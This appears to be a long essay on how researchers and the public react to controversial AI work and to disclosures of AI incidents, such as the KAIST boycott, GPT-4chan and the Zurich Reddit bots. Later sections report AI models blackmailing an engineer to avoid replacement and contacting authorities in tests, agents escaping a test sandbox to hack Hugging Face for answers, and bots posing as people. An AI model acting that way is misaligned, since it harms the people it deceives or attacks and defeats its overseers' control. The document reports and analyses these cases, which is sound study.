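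Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, asked KAIST for assurances and did not get them. Discover's *Boycott Threat Terminated 'Killer Robot' Project* reports that he waited two weeks before proposing a boycott. The *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (2018) appeared on 4 April. Its 56 signatories, researchers in 30 countries, promised not to visit KAIST, host its visitors or contribute to any of its research projects until its president gave assurances that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control". They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, among the best-known people in the field. None gave an address in South Korea.

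KAIST answered within hours, according to TRT World's *AI researchers end ban after S Korean university says no*. *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute* (Conn, 2018) reproduces the exchange that followed. Shin said on 5 April that KAIST had no intention of developing "lethal autonomous weapons systems and killer robots". He also promised that the university would do no research "counter to human dignity", including work on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. The signatories called off the boycott on 9 April, five days after it began.

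The boycott was unusually orderly for a hostile response. Walsh had asked privately first, and the letter stated exactly what would end the boycott. The signatories objected to the work, not to the university's openness about it, and would surely have been at least as angry if a journalist had discovered the laboratory. They also did not object to all military research. Walsh told Times Higher Education that clearing a minefield was a perfect job for a robot (*Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off*, 2018).

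It is harder to say what the boycott achieved. Shin promised to limit what the centre did, but not to close it or end its partnership with Hanwha, and he maintained that KAIST had never planned to develop autonomous weapons. If that was true, the signatories gained a public commitment but changed nothing in the laboratory. If it was false, they may have stopped work on such weapons, or only changed how the university described it. The letter did not define "meaningful human control", and the signatories took Shin's word. Even so, staff and students can later hold the university to its public promise.

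The signatories had picked a target that a boycott could hurt. Walsh said at the time that the United States, China, Russia and Britain were all developing prototypes of autonomous weapons. Losing visits from foreign professors would hardly affect a defence ministry, but a research university depends on them. The timing also helped, because diplomats were about to meet in Geneva to discuss these weapons, and Walsh hoped the boycott would add some urgency. A university that announces a controversial project at such a time may become the target of a protest against the wider arms race.

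A survey by Zhang and colleagues the following year suggested that few kinds of AI research would have united so many people. Thousands of researchers had already signed Walsh's 2015 letter against autonomous weapons, so he knew where to look for allies.

### Seventy-two plans for general AI

By that standard, one might expect an uproar over groups that say they are building artificial general intelligence (AGI). Many researchers think AGI could be far more dangerous than an armed quadcopter, and its developers announce their goal years before they can achieve it.

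*A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) was the first attempt to list all artificial general intelligence (AGI) projects. It found 45, mostly in universities and companies. The academic projects tended to say they wanted to advance knowledge and were less likely to work on safety, while the corporate ones tended to say they wanted to benefit humanity. Most of the 45 projects published their code.

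Three years later, *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) repeated the exercise with a wider search. It found 72 active projects based in 37 countries. About half were in private companies, and about half published their code. Nine had identifiable military connections, mostly for basic research. More than half stated humanitarian goals, but most were not active on safety, and some openly dismissed the subject.

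Neither survey covered how colleagues had responded, but the search results offer some evidence. Using better search methods, Fitzgerald and colleagues found that about 70 projects had already been active in 2017, so most of the apparent growth from 45 projects to 72 was not real. A specialist who set out to find every such project to study its risks had therefore missed at least 25 of them, more than a third. Most of these groups stated their purpose on their own websites. If other researchers had been denouncing them, or helping them with safety, a specialist would have had less trouble finding them.

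The projects' survival suggests something similar. Of the 70 active in 2017, 57 were still active in 2020. Small research projects close for many ordinary reasons, so if colleagues were trying to shut these ones down, they had little success.

Other researchers may have ignored most announcements of general AI projects because they didn't believe them, and in most cases they were probably right. The largest projects had over a hundred times as many staff as the smallest, and Fitzgerald and colleagues kept a separate list of groups that claimed to work on general AI but showed no other sign of doing so. The survey also relied on published information, mainly in English, so an ignored project in another language would not have appeared.

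Disbelief can't be the whole explanation, because some eminent people were involved. Two signatories of the KAIST letter, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Kristinn Thórisson, were working on projects that appear in the 2020 survey. They could consistently boycott a university over weapons while pursuing general AI themselves, because they objected to autonomous weapons, not to capable machines in general. The academic study of general AI also had its own society, journal and conferences, so a researcher who announced such a project there in 2018 wasn't breaking a taboo.

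### Mechanize

DeepMind and OpenAI, the two best-known companies in the 2020 survey, became rich and famous, and building general AI stopped being an eccentric ambition. Newer companies announce narrower or more provocative versions of that goal, and some of them face anger.

In April 2025, three researchers from Epoch AI, a research group, announced a company called Mechanize, which would build simulated workplaces and tests for training AI agents. Its eventual aim was to automate the whole economy. Its website described the market as "absurdly large", since the world's workers earn about $60 trillion a year. Dyos (2025) reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* that social media users ridiculed Tamay Besiroglu, one of the founders. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called him a traitor. Others asked whether Epoch's research had been serving AI companies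 all along.

Critics who accused the founders of treachery assumed that the founders had shared their worries about AI risk. Epoch had received money from donors who worried about AI risk, and some people in those circles wondered whether it should offer to return any of it. Others pointed out that the founders had publicly doubted the usual arguments about AI risk for some time. On this view, the founders had misled nobody, and the critics had assumed that anyone who studied AI's progress so carefully must be afraid of it. Epoch shared the announcement and wished its departing staff well.

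Much of the anger was therefore about loyalty, and a stranger with the same business plan might have angered people less. Dyos mentions several other start-ups that promised to replace workers in particular jobs. Economists and policy experts criticised them severely, but investors and companies hoping to save money welcomed them.

eWeek reported that negative reactions to Mechanize outnumbered positive ones on social media, but Besiroglu carried on. The company's investors included Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. A reasonable founder who had foreseen both the reaction and the investment would probably still have announced the company, so most of the abuse, though unpleasant, falls short of the threshold for hostility. Epoch may have suffered more than Mechanize did, because a research group that sells nothing depends on people believing it is impartial.

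### Criticism from inside the companies

The most serious criticism of the largest developers comes from their own staff. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies signed a public statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. A copy of the list from 28 July (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Almost a quarter signed anonymously, which suggests that some expected trouble at work or elsewhere. Yet the named signatories include Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

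Staff petitions usually pressure management, as the one at Google over Project Maven did. When the chief executive also signs, it is less clear who is pressuring whom. The signatories seem to have been addressing rivals and governments as much as their own employers, since no company wants to slow down alone.

The same tension came to a head in September. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* describes a week in which OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, announced that it had reached its goal of creating an "automated research intern", and revealed that an unreleased model had proved one of mathematics' seven Millennium Prize problems. The research intern is the clearest case here of a risky plan carried through. An AI system that does AI research can help to build its own more powerful successors, and OpenAI raised serious safety questions about this itself. Its chief scientist,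 Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going responsibly at full speed for much longer. (Alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend.)

Some colleagues responded harshly. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had signed the July statement, resigned and said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making a superintelligent system safe, but he thought the company was trying its best.

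Coxon's departure and accusation count as a hostile response. He objected to the race between the companies, and would have had as much reason to leave if they had said less about it. Most of the others who signed in July presumably stayed, and people who stay at a company go on building what it announced. They may be right to stay, since a safety researcher who leaves gives up whatever influence the job carried, and the company can hire someone less worried. But an employee who objects and keeps working still helps the company a great deal.

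People outside the laboratories did more to encourage the companies than to restrain them. Jensen Huang, who runs NVIDIA, welcomed the new models as the arrival of general AI. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, ruled out a pause because China would not pause. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, questioned whether the companies wanted restraint as much as they claimed, since OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. If Bores is right, some of those who called for somebody to slow the race risked little by doing so.

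### Indifference or reward

The more common response depends on whether one counts all projects equally or gives larger ones more weight. Most of the groups that have announced a plan to build general AI were small, and as far as anyone can tell the research community ignored them. The few that became large attracted staff, investors and computing power, along with a great deal of criticism. The projects most likely to succeed are therefore usually rewarded. Investors mostly fund them for the prospect of profit, not for an honest warning about risk, but a company that kept the same plan secret might raise less money because fewer people would hear of it.

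Such rewards show that a cooperative response may feel kind to a developer without reducing the risk. Google's loan of computers helped Leahy but made a release more likely. Clark and Shlegeris also helped him, and as a result he held the model back.

A boycott like the one against KAIST would be much harder to organise against a large AI company. The signatories in 2018 gave up some visits to one foreign university, and Shin could satisfy them with a promise that left his laboratory open. Many AI researchers now work for these companies, hope to, or use their models every day, so they would give up much more by joining a boycott. A company founded to build general AI also could not satisfy its critics with a promise like Shin's, because they fear general AI itself.

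## Publishing work that colleagues condemn

KAIST's president could end the boycott with a promise because the university's centre had only just opened. Researchers who have already published something have less to offer their critics, because withdrawing a paper or deleting a file doesn't retrieve the copies already made or undo a deception. Four such disputes between 2017 and 2025 led to organised condemnation. In each, some people objected to the work itself and others to how its makers had released it or whom they had involved without asking.

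### Sexual orientation from photographs

In September 2017 Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University posted a paper reporting that software could judge from photographs whether someone was gay better than people could. They used existing face-recognition software, which turns each face into a list of numbers so that it can match two pictures of the same person, and found that these numbers differed slightly between gay and straight people. MIT Technology Review (2017) reported that they had trained their system on pictures from dating sites, where people state their orientation.

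*Author Note*, Kosinski and Wang's reply to critics, last updated in 2022, gives the program's accuracy as 91% for men and 83% for women. These figures are how often the program correctly identified the gay person when shown one gay person and one straight person. Picking gay people out of a crowd is much harder, which the note illustrates with an example in which the program ranks 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, from most to least likely to be gay.

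| Men the program ranks highest | Number who are gay | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Top 30 | 23 | 77% |
| Top 100 | 47 | 47% |
| All 1,000 | 70 | 7% |

If police arrested the top hundred men, they would arrest 53 straight men and miss 23 of the gay men. Few people would call that 91% accurate, but a government that persecutes gay people might accept those errors.

AI Business described the internet as "ablaze" with concern and outrage. GLAAD and the Human Rights Campaign, two American gay rights organisations, issued a press release against the study. Kosinski and Wang called the press release irresponsible. Neither organisation belongs to the AI research community, and the press release was not a letter for researchers to sign, so the episode is weaker evidence about researchers than the open letters that came later.

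Many critics called the study pseudoscience and compared it to physiognomy, the old practice of reading character from faces. They also pointed out that it covered only white people and left out bisexual people, and that the program might have picked up on hairstyles or flattering photographs. Kosinski and Wang accepted most of these limits but argued that none of them invalidated the result. Given only the outline of a face, the program was still right more than 70% of the time for men and more than 60% for women. Kosinski and Wang also list two replications by other teams that used their own pictures. The replications make the finding hard to dismiss, but they don't establish whether the program responds to bone structure or to grooming. Kosinski and Wang reply that the threat to privacy is much the same either way.

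A critic can accept the result and still think that nobody should have published it. Kosinski and Wang say the result disturbed them and they spent a long time deciding whether to publish. They did so because companies and governments already had such tools, as some patents suggested, and gay people deserved to know. They add that they used only standard methods, so they gave no advantage to anyone who wanted to invade people's privacy. Kosinski had some reason to believe that warnings work. In 2013 he had shown that a person's Facebook "likes" reveal intimate traits, and within weeks Facebook stopped making likes public by default.

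This defence works better for technology companies, which had little to learn from the study, than for a police force that had never considered the idea and could now learn that it worked. Stanford's review board had approved the study, and Wang and Kosinski put anonymised data and analysis code online with its permission. But the people in the pictures had posted them to find a partner, and the board's approval doesn't mean they would have agreed to this use.

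### Criminals from photographs

In May 2020 Harrisburg University in Pennsylvania announced a paper called "A Deep Neural Network Model to Predict Criminality Using Image Processing". In *The self-perpetuating social feedback loops in AI-based predictive policing*, Dawson quotes the claim that the software could tell from a picture of someone's face whether they were a criminal, with "80 percent accuracy and with no racial bias". The university expected the paper to appear in a book series from Springer, a large academic publisher.

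A researcher called on Twitter for an open letter, and the people who answered formed the Coalition for Critical Technology. Two of its founders joke in Radical AI's *Resistance Against the Tech to Prison Pipeline* that the coalition is the best thing ever to come out of a "rage tweet". VentureBeat counted more than 1,000 signatures on the letter from researchers, practitioners and others, compared with 56 for the KAIST boycott. iTnews' *Scientists want 'Minority Report' pre-crime face recognition AI stopped* later put the letter's total at over 1,500.

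The signatories objected to the research itself and thought that better data would not fix its problems. Legal IT Insider quotes their argument that the category of "criminality" is racially biased. Researchers have to train such a program on pictures of people whom the police and the courts have labelled as criminals. If the police arrest black people more readily than white people for the same behaviour, the program learns whom the police arrest. It could then match the official records very well and still be no guide to who commits crimes. The university had tried to pre-empt this objection by claiming that the software had no racial bias, but a program can treat every face consistently and still reproduce the bias in its labels.

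They also argued that publication itself would do harm, because a major publisher would lend respectability to a discredited idea and make police forces more likely to use it. They asked Springer to withdraw the paper and to condemn the use of criminal justice statistics to predict criminality. According to iTnews, they wanted it to withdraw similar studies too. The Coalition for Critical Technology's *Who We Are* confirms that the Harrisburg paper was only one example of the trend its founders had in mind.

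Ending a whole line of research is a much larger demand than rejecting one bad paper, and not everyone who thought the paper was bad would have agreed with it. Filter's *Abolitionist Scientists Challenge Crime Prediction Software Research* places the letter within a wider campaign against the use of technology in policing and prisons. Some people may have signed because of the statistics and others because of the politics, so the number of signatures doesn't show how many wanted to end the whole line of research.

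### A bot on a hateful forum

Yannic Kilcher makes YouTube videos about machine learning and was chief technology officer of the company DeepJudge. In 2022 he created GPT-4chan by further training GPT-J, an open language model, on more than three million threads from "Politically Incorrect", a notoriously racist board on the website 4chan. He then used the model to publish more than 30,000 posts on the same board without disclosing that a machine had written them, and he made the model available on Hugging Face.

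Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford, and Rob Reich, a political scientist there, led the response. AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber’s language model prank* reports that the signatories of their statement worked at universities and at companies including DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI. By 5 July, 360 people had signed. Yoshua Bengio and Toby Walsh, who had signed the KAIST letter, also signed this statement.

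Liang and Reich accepted that a researcher might reasonably train a model on hateful text, for example to learn to detect it, but they called it irresponsible to let the model post on a forum, where it deceived people and added to the abuse. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, made a similar distinction. According to Fortune (2022), he called the posting experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" and said that his company would probably have tried to discourage Kilcher if he had asked first. Unlike Leahy, Kilcher had not asked, and his critics heard of the experiment only after it was over.

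The model posed a separate problem from the bot because people could download it. Vee notes in *Automated Trolling* that anyone with a little technical knowledge could use it to produce more text like the bot's. Fortune reports that people had downloaded it more than 1,000 times before Delangue restricted access.

Kilcher described the project as a prank and "light-hearted trolling". He also asked his critics for a concrete instance of harm, and complained that one of them had ignored the question twice. The question was reasonable, since the board was already full of such language and it would be hard to trace any injury to one more post. But the complaint about deception doesn't depend on harm, because people on the board were arguing with a machine they took for a person.

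Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* said that a letter condemning a single independent researcher smelled of "unnecessary pitchfork behaviour". The letter's organisers had weakened their position a little by writing that the AI community lacked norms for releasing such models, since it is harder to censure someone for breaking norms that don't exist. But flooding a forum with fake racists is clearly wrong even without a new norm. Public censure by 360 colleagues, many of them eminent, would make most independent researchers hesitate, so it counts as a hostile response.

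### The Zurich experiment

The Reddit forum r/changemyview had about 3.8 million members, according to Ho (2025). Users post an opinion, invite others to argue them out of it, and award a "delta" to anyone who succeeds. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team linked to the University of Zurich ran AI-written accounts on the forum to see how well the accounts could change people's minds.

According to *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026), the team behind the Reddit experiment used 34 accounts to post more than 1,500 comments. For each post, language models wrote sixteen possible replies, another model ranked them in a tournament, and the accounts posted the winner after a random delay. To personalise some of the replies, a model first read the target's old posts and guessed their sex, age, ethnicity, location and politics. The accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor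 and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. In *Secret AI experiment on Reddit accused of ethical violations* (Coleman), Matt Hodgkinson of the Directory of Open Access Journals asks, "Do chatbots have better ethics than universities?" and points out that the team had told the model that the participants had given consent.

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment on 17 March, after it had ended, and the moderators told the members on 26 April. By then there was a draft of the results. Vice's *AI Chatbots Just Ran a Mind-Control Experiment on Reddit* reports that, in the draft, the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, measured by the number of deltas they received.

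This time the pressure came mostly through complaints and lawyers, not a long list of signatures. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to block publication. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I’ve ever seen", according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). In the Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025), Sarah Gilbert, Michael Zimmer and Nathan Matias made clear that they thought it unethical. Reddit's chief lawyer, Ben Lee, promised "formal legal demands" against the university and the team, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.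 In *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, Willison (2025) found much wrong with the project but granted that humans had at least reviewed the comments.

Critics objected that the team had manipulated forum members without asking them, but hardly anyone objected to its research question. One moderator told Retraction Watch that the forum was happy to help researchers, especially those who asked first, and had a list of studies it had taken part in. The Decoder reports that the moderators also feared publication would encourage similar experiments, while the researchers argued that their findings would help people defend themselves against manipulation. The university at first sided with the researchers, saying that the insights were too important, and the risks too small, to justify suppressing the findings.

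The team's main defence was that telling people about the AI would have made the study impossible. The argument has some merit, since people behave differently when they know they are talking to a bot. But Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* describes the usual compromise in misinformation research, in which participants know they are in a study but not exactly what it is about. The article also quotes Dominique Sprumont, who chairs a Swiss research ethics commission, on the quality of the work: "Bad science is bad ethics." Forum members had asked how the team could be sure that the accounts it was persuading belonged to people.

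The researchers eventually made a full apology and decided not to publish the Reddit study. They never gave their names because they feared reprisals. The university formally warned the principal investigator, but said that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the study began, and that none of its staff or students were working on it by then. In April 2024, its ethics committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and to follow Reddit's rules. Retraction Watch later learned that the researchers had not taken this advice.

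The members were angry about the experiment itself, and the researchers' admission did little to reduce that anger. The members would have been at least as angry if a journalist had uncovered the bots.

### Why these four

Some of the work that colleagues condemned had obvious victims, some was poor science, and some came from researchers with no powerful institution to protect them.

Victims were easiest to identify in the Reddit experiment, because they could read the comments and complain. Gay people and black people could also see what the two face studies might mean for them. GPT-4chan fits this pattern less well. It deceived users of a forum that few of the signatories would have wanted to defend, and Kilcher's critics condemned him without naming anyone he had hurt. They seem to have cared more about the example he set.

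People would have condemned this work even if the science had been good, though its flaws made it easier to condemn. Many people would have disliked the Stanford result even more if others had replicated it. The signatories of the Harrisburg letter thought that no amount of skill could make the project acceptable, and the bots' reported success was part of what alarmed people on Reddit.

Institutional standing explains least about who gets criticised. Wang and Kosinski were criticised despite working at Stanford, and in 2014 academics, lawyers and politicians attacked Facebook, which is more powerful still, for secretly altering thousands of people's news feeds to study the effect on their moods. Standing may matter more to what happens after the criticism. Wang and Kosinski had Stanford's approval and the support of a leading psychology journal, and their paper came out in 2018 as planned.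 Kilcher had no such backing and lost control of his model's distribution within days. The Zurich team lost its university's support, and its paper went unpublished. The link is only tentative, because there are so few cases and the Zurich team had also done something worse than Wang and Kosinski had.

Early in 2025, OpenAI also used r/changemyview to test how persuasive its models were. It worked from a downloaded copy of the discussions, so its models never argued with the members. The question was just as sensitive, and OpenAI had more to gain from a persuasive model than a university did. Yet the moderators cited its study as proof that the Zurich team could have done the research without experimenting on people who had not consented.

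OpenAI had an agreement with Reddit to use its content, but the members had not individually agreed to this either. Researchers constantly use people's posts without individual consent. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 review of studies that used Reddit data, only 13.9% of which mentioned an ethics board or anything similar. People seem to tolerate strangers analysing what they wrote, as long as nobody tries to manipulate them. OpenAI's money and its deal with Reddit may also have helped, so the comparison doesn't entirely rule out power as an explanation, but the reason the moderators gave was about consent.

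### What happened afterwards

The Zurich team's result is the only one of these that was certainly withdrawn because of condemnation. It's hard to tell whether the Harrisburg letter affected the paper, because publishers also reject papers for ordinary scientific reasons, and referees' reports are usually private. The Stanford paper stayed in print, and in 2022 the same journal published one of the replications.

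After the Zurich paper was withdrawn, the moderators released the bots' comments with Reddit's permission, and other researchers have studied them. Jaidka and Ahmed found that about 43% of the comments claimed an identity for the writer, such as a profession or a past trauma, and that 65% appealed to experience that no machine could have had. They used a language model to label the comments and checked samples by hand. The withdrawn draft is still the only source on how well the bots' arguments worked.

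The organisations that hosted or approved the work changed their practices more than the researchers changed their choice of subjects. Hugging Face's engineers hurriedly built a way to restrict access to a model the morning after the GPT-4chan row reached them. Zurich's ethics committee promised stricter reviews and said it would consult online communities before experiments. Reddit said it had improved its automatic detection, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. Conferences had begun their own ethics reviews in 2020, but none of these four projects depended on an AI conference for its audience.

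Researchers have continued to study persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), people who had agreed to take part argued with either a person or a machine without being told which. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) came closer to what the Zurich team had tried. The researchers built a chatbot for everyday use and gave it to 3,160 people, who knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material. For eight weeks, some of them had a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.

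The secret arguments moved opinion by only 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 0.36. Participants with the secret version were slightly more likely to suspect that it was trying to persuade them. Velez and colleagues admit that the warning may have put people on their guard, so their method isn't a perfect substitute for the Zurich one. But it shows that researchers can study covert persuasion on willing participants. The study appeared in late November 2026, too recently to judge how colleagues will respond. Asking for consent was normal practice long before the row over Reddit, so the study isn't evidence that researchers learned from it.

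The outcry over Facebook in 2014 did not stop the Zurich team, and the outcry over Stanford in 2017 did not stop the Harrisburg team. People outside universities face even fewer constraints. Koebler (2026), in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, found that companies selling peptides were spamming a Reddit forum so that chatbots would repeat their posts. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) reports that Reddit asks an account to prove it is human only when Reddit already suspects a bot, and that about 40 cents' worth of bought votes can raise a planted post high enough for chatbots to quote it. Unlike the Zurich team, these companies have no reason to write to the moderators afterwards.

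## Reporting dangers and accidents in one's own systems

The Zurich team had deceived the forum's members for four months before it wrote to the moderators, so it had little goodwill to draw on. A developer who reports a danger before anyone gets hurt might hope for a better reception, and a small American drug company received one in 2022.

### A warning about poisons

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, in Raleigh, North Carolina, uses AI to look for new medicines. In 2021 a Swiss government laboratory for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons held a conference on how people might misuse such tools, and the company's researchers tested whether their own software could design poisons. Patja, Sewell and colleagues (2022) explain in *Sean Ekins and Filippa Lentzos on a Teachable Moment for Dual-Use* that the software could design thousands within hours, some apparently at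 least as toxic as a known nerve agent.

Fabio Urbina, company head Sean Ekins and two outside security experts published the finding in a journal in March 2022. They withheld the technical details but worried that a hostile state might still build on what they had "vaguely described". They were also nervous about their own position. In a passage reproduced in Law in Action's *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Produce Better Chemical Weapons*, they wondered whether enthusiasm for AI-designed drugs would turn into "public shaming and decreased investment".

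As far as an outsider can tell, disclosing the work didn't lead officials to shun the company. Filippa Lentzos, one of the security experts, hoped the work would be a "useful springboard for policy development", according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, and policymakers did take an interest. Ekins presented the work to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*. In July 2024 he gave the talk again at a US government seminar on chemical security. His slides, Ekins (2024), *The Dark Side of AI*, list more than 20 grants worth about $21.2 million since 2016, but that total includes years before the paper, so it doesn't prove that funding held up afterwards.

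Some people thought the warning was exaggerated. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, called the prospect of AI inventing chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre" and said the world already had enough such weapons. The criticism was about the size of the danger, and it did not harm the company.

The researchers were easy to treat kindly because they had hurt nobody and had not put a tool online, and because two of the four were security experts who could vouch for the decision to publish. Most of the people known to have responded also work on chemical threats and want to hear about new ones. Few of the known responses came from AI researchers, so the case is better evidence of how security officials respond than of how AI researchers do.

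### Blackmail in a test

Anthropic met a harsher response in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with a long safety report. In one test, researchers had the model act as an assistant at an invented company and let it read emails implying that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair, and did so in 84% of runs in one version of the test. In other tests, the model had wide access to a computer, instructions to act boldly, and evidence that its users were doing something seriously wrong. It often locked them out of their systems or wrote to journalists and the police.

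The engineer was fictional, and Anthropic had designed the story to leave the model few other options. Much of the anger concerned the messages to outsiders. An Anthropic researcher had described them in a short post on X, and many readers thought the product would treat paying customers this way. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, called the behaviour a betrayal of trust and advised people not to use Claude until Anthropic changed it. The researcher deleted the post and explained that the model did not do this in normal use.

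Even so, the critics had a point. A model that acts on signs of wrongdoing will sometimes act against innocent people, and a business can't recall confidential files once its AI assistant has sent them to a newspaper.

Anthropic's defenders answered that the company had voluntarily tested for bad behaviour and published the results. If customers leave the company that reports a problem, other companies learn to test less or to say less about what they find. The defenders soon gained some support. In June Anthropic ran a similar blackmail test on 16 models from several developers, and leading models from OpenAI, Google and xAI also resorted to blackmail. A customer who had switched to one of those rivals in May to avoid this behaviour would have moved, without warning, to a model that also blackmailed in tests.

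Criticising a company for risky behaviour isn't punishing it for reporting that behaviour, and a company that could escape all criticism by confessing would have less reason to fix anything. A critic can also praise the report while criticising the behaviour, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz did in 2026. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) reported that a model built for long tasks had failed in new ways during limited internal use. OpenAI's existing tests had missed these failures, so it paused access and wrote new tests. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Mowshowitz, posting as thezvi, wrote that OpenAI had "done a good thing" both by pausing and by telling the public in detail. He then severely criticised the company for the kind of model it had built.

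Customers can't easily separate their reaction to a model's behaviour from their reaction to the company's disclosure of it. A cancelled contract costs the company the same amount whether the customer objects to the behaviour or wants to punish the company for disclosing it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The day after that post, on 21 July, OpenAI had to report a much worse incident, in which its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The agents had been taking a test of hacking ability and had escaped from their isolated environment to look for the answers on Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face had announced the break-in on 16 July. Its notice, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), attributed the attack to "an autonomous AI agent system" but didn't say who was responsible, because the company didn't know. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's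 monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and its staff made the connection with Hugging Face the next day.

Critics later pointed out that OpenAI admitted its role only after Hugging Face, the victim, had announced the attack. This is true, but nobody had publicly accused OpenAI, and it did so a day after working out what had happened. It may have had little choice, because an investigator might well have traced the attack to OpenAI. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement and, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, had logged more than 17,000 attack events.

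Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, was forgiving. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent". In OpenAI's announcement of 21 July (OpenAI, 2026), he also thanked the company for its collaboration. Hugging Face had tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work. OpenAI then gave it access without those restrictions, and the two companies investigated the attack together.

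In return, Delangue asked OpenAI's executives at a meeting to release the details for others to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* points out that Hugging Face had commercial interests. It benefits when people use open-weight models, and it had used one to analyse the attack after the filters hindered its work. Some people then praised that model for fighting off the intruders, although it was only used to analyse the logs afterwards. Delangue's gratitude may have been sincere, but a public quarrel with OpenAI would probably have been worse for his company.

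### Questions from researchers

Other researchers mostly objected to what OpenAI had left out and asked it to disclose more. In *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said the company should share far more so that others could learn from the incident. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, wanted a detailed transcript. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, posted a list of 13 points to investigate.

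OpenAI gave them much of what they wanted. Five days after Forlini reported Greenblatt's questions, it announced that Redwood and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, were examining how its agents had behaved. On 26 August it published a full technical report and called the incident a "warning shot", and METR and Redwood published their own findings the same day. Critics of an AI company rarely get to carry out the inquiry they asked for. The arrangement also helped OpenAI, because people who distrusted its account could read METR's and Redwood's.

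Some people suspected hype, as they had with GPT-2. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had paused training after the break-in. Astral Codex Ten took the pause as evidence against the marketing theory, since a company would be unlikely to invent an incident that interrupted its own training. It added that this argument depended on Altman telling the whole truth.

Anthropic reported in the same month that its own models had hacked into three organisations during tests. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic's. The second report made it harder to treat escaping agents as one careless company's problem, which OpenAI probably welcomed.

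### Deadlines for bad news

In early September, outsiders again disclosed an incident before OpenAI did. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by AI agents on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the episode the day after the researchers published, and admitted that it had not told the public. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks.

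OpenAI said that neither it nor the field had a clear standard for reporting misalignment, its word for models that act against what their developers intend. But The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that OpenAI had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The company seems to have regarded the wiki posts as a research finding, while the break-in had harmed someone else's security. The distinction is fair, but a developer that decides for itself which accidents are only research findings has an obvious temptation to under-report.

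On 16 September OpenAI announced its own process. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, describe how it works. Any employee may flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams then put it on one of three tracks:

- if it is ready for disclosure, OpenAI publishes it within six business days;
- if it needs a minor investigation, OpenAI publishes it within 12 business days;
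- if it needs a larger one, usually because the case is complex and involves another organisation, publication takes longer.

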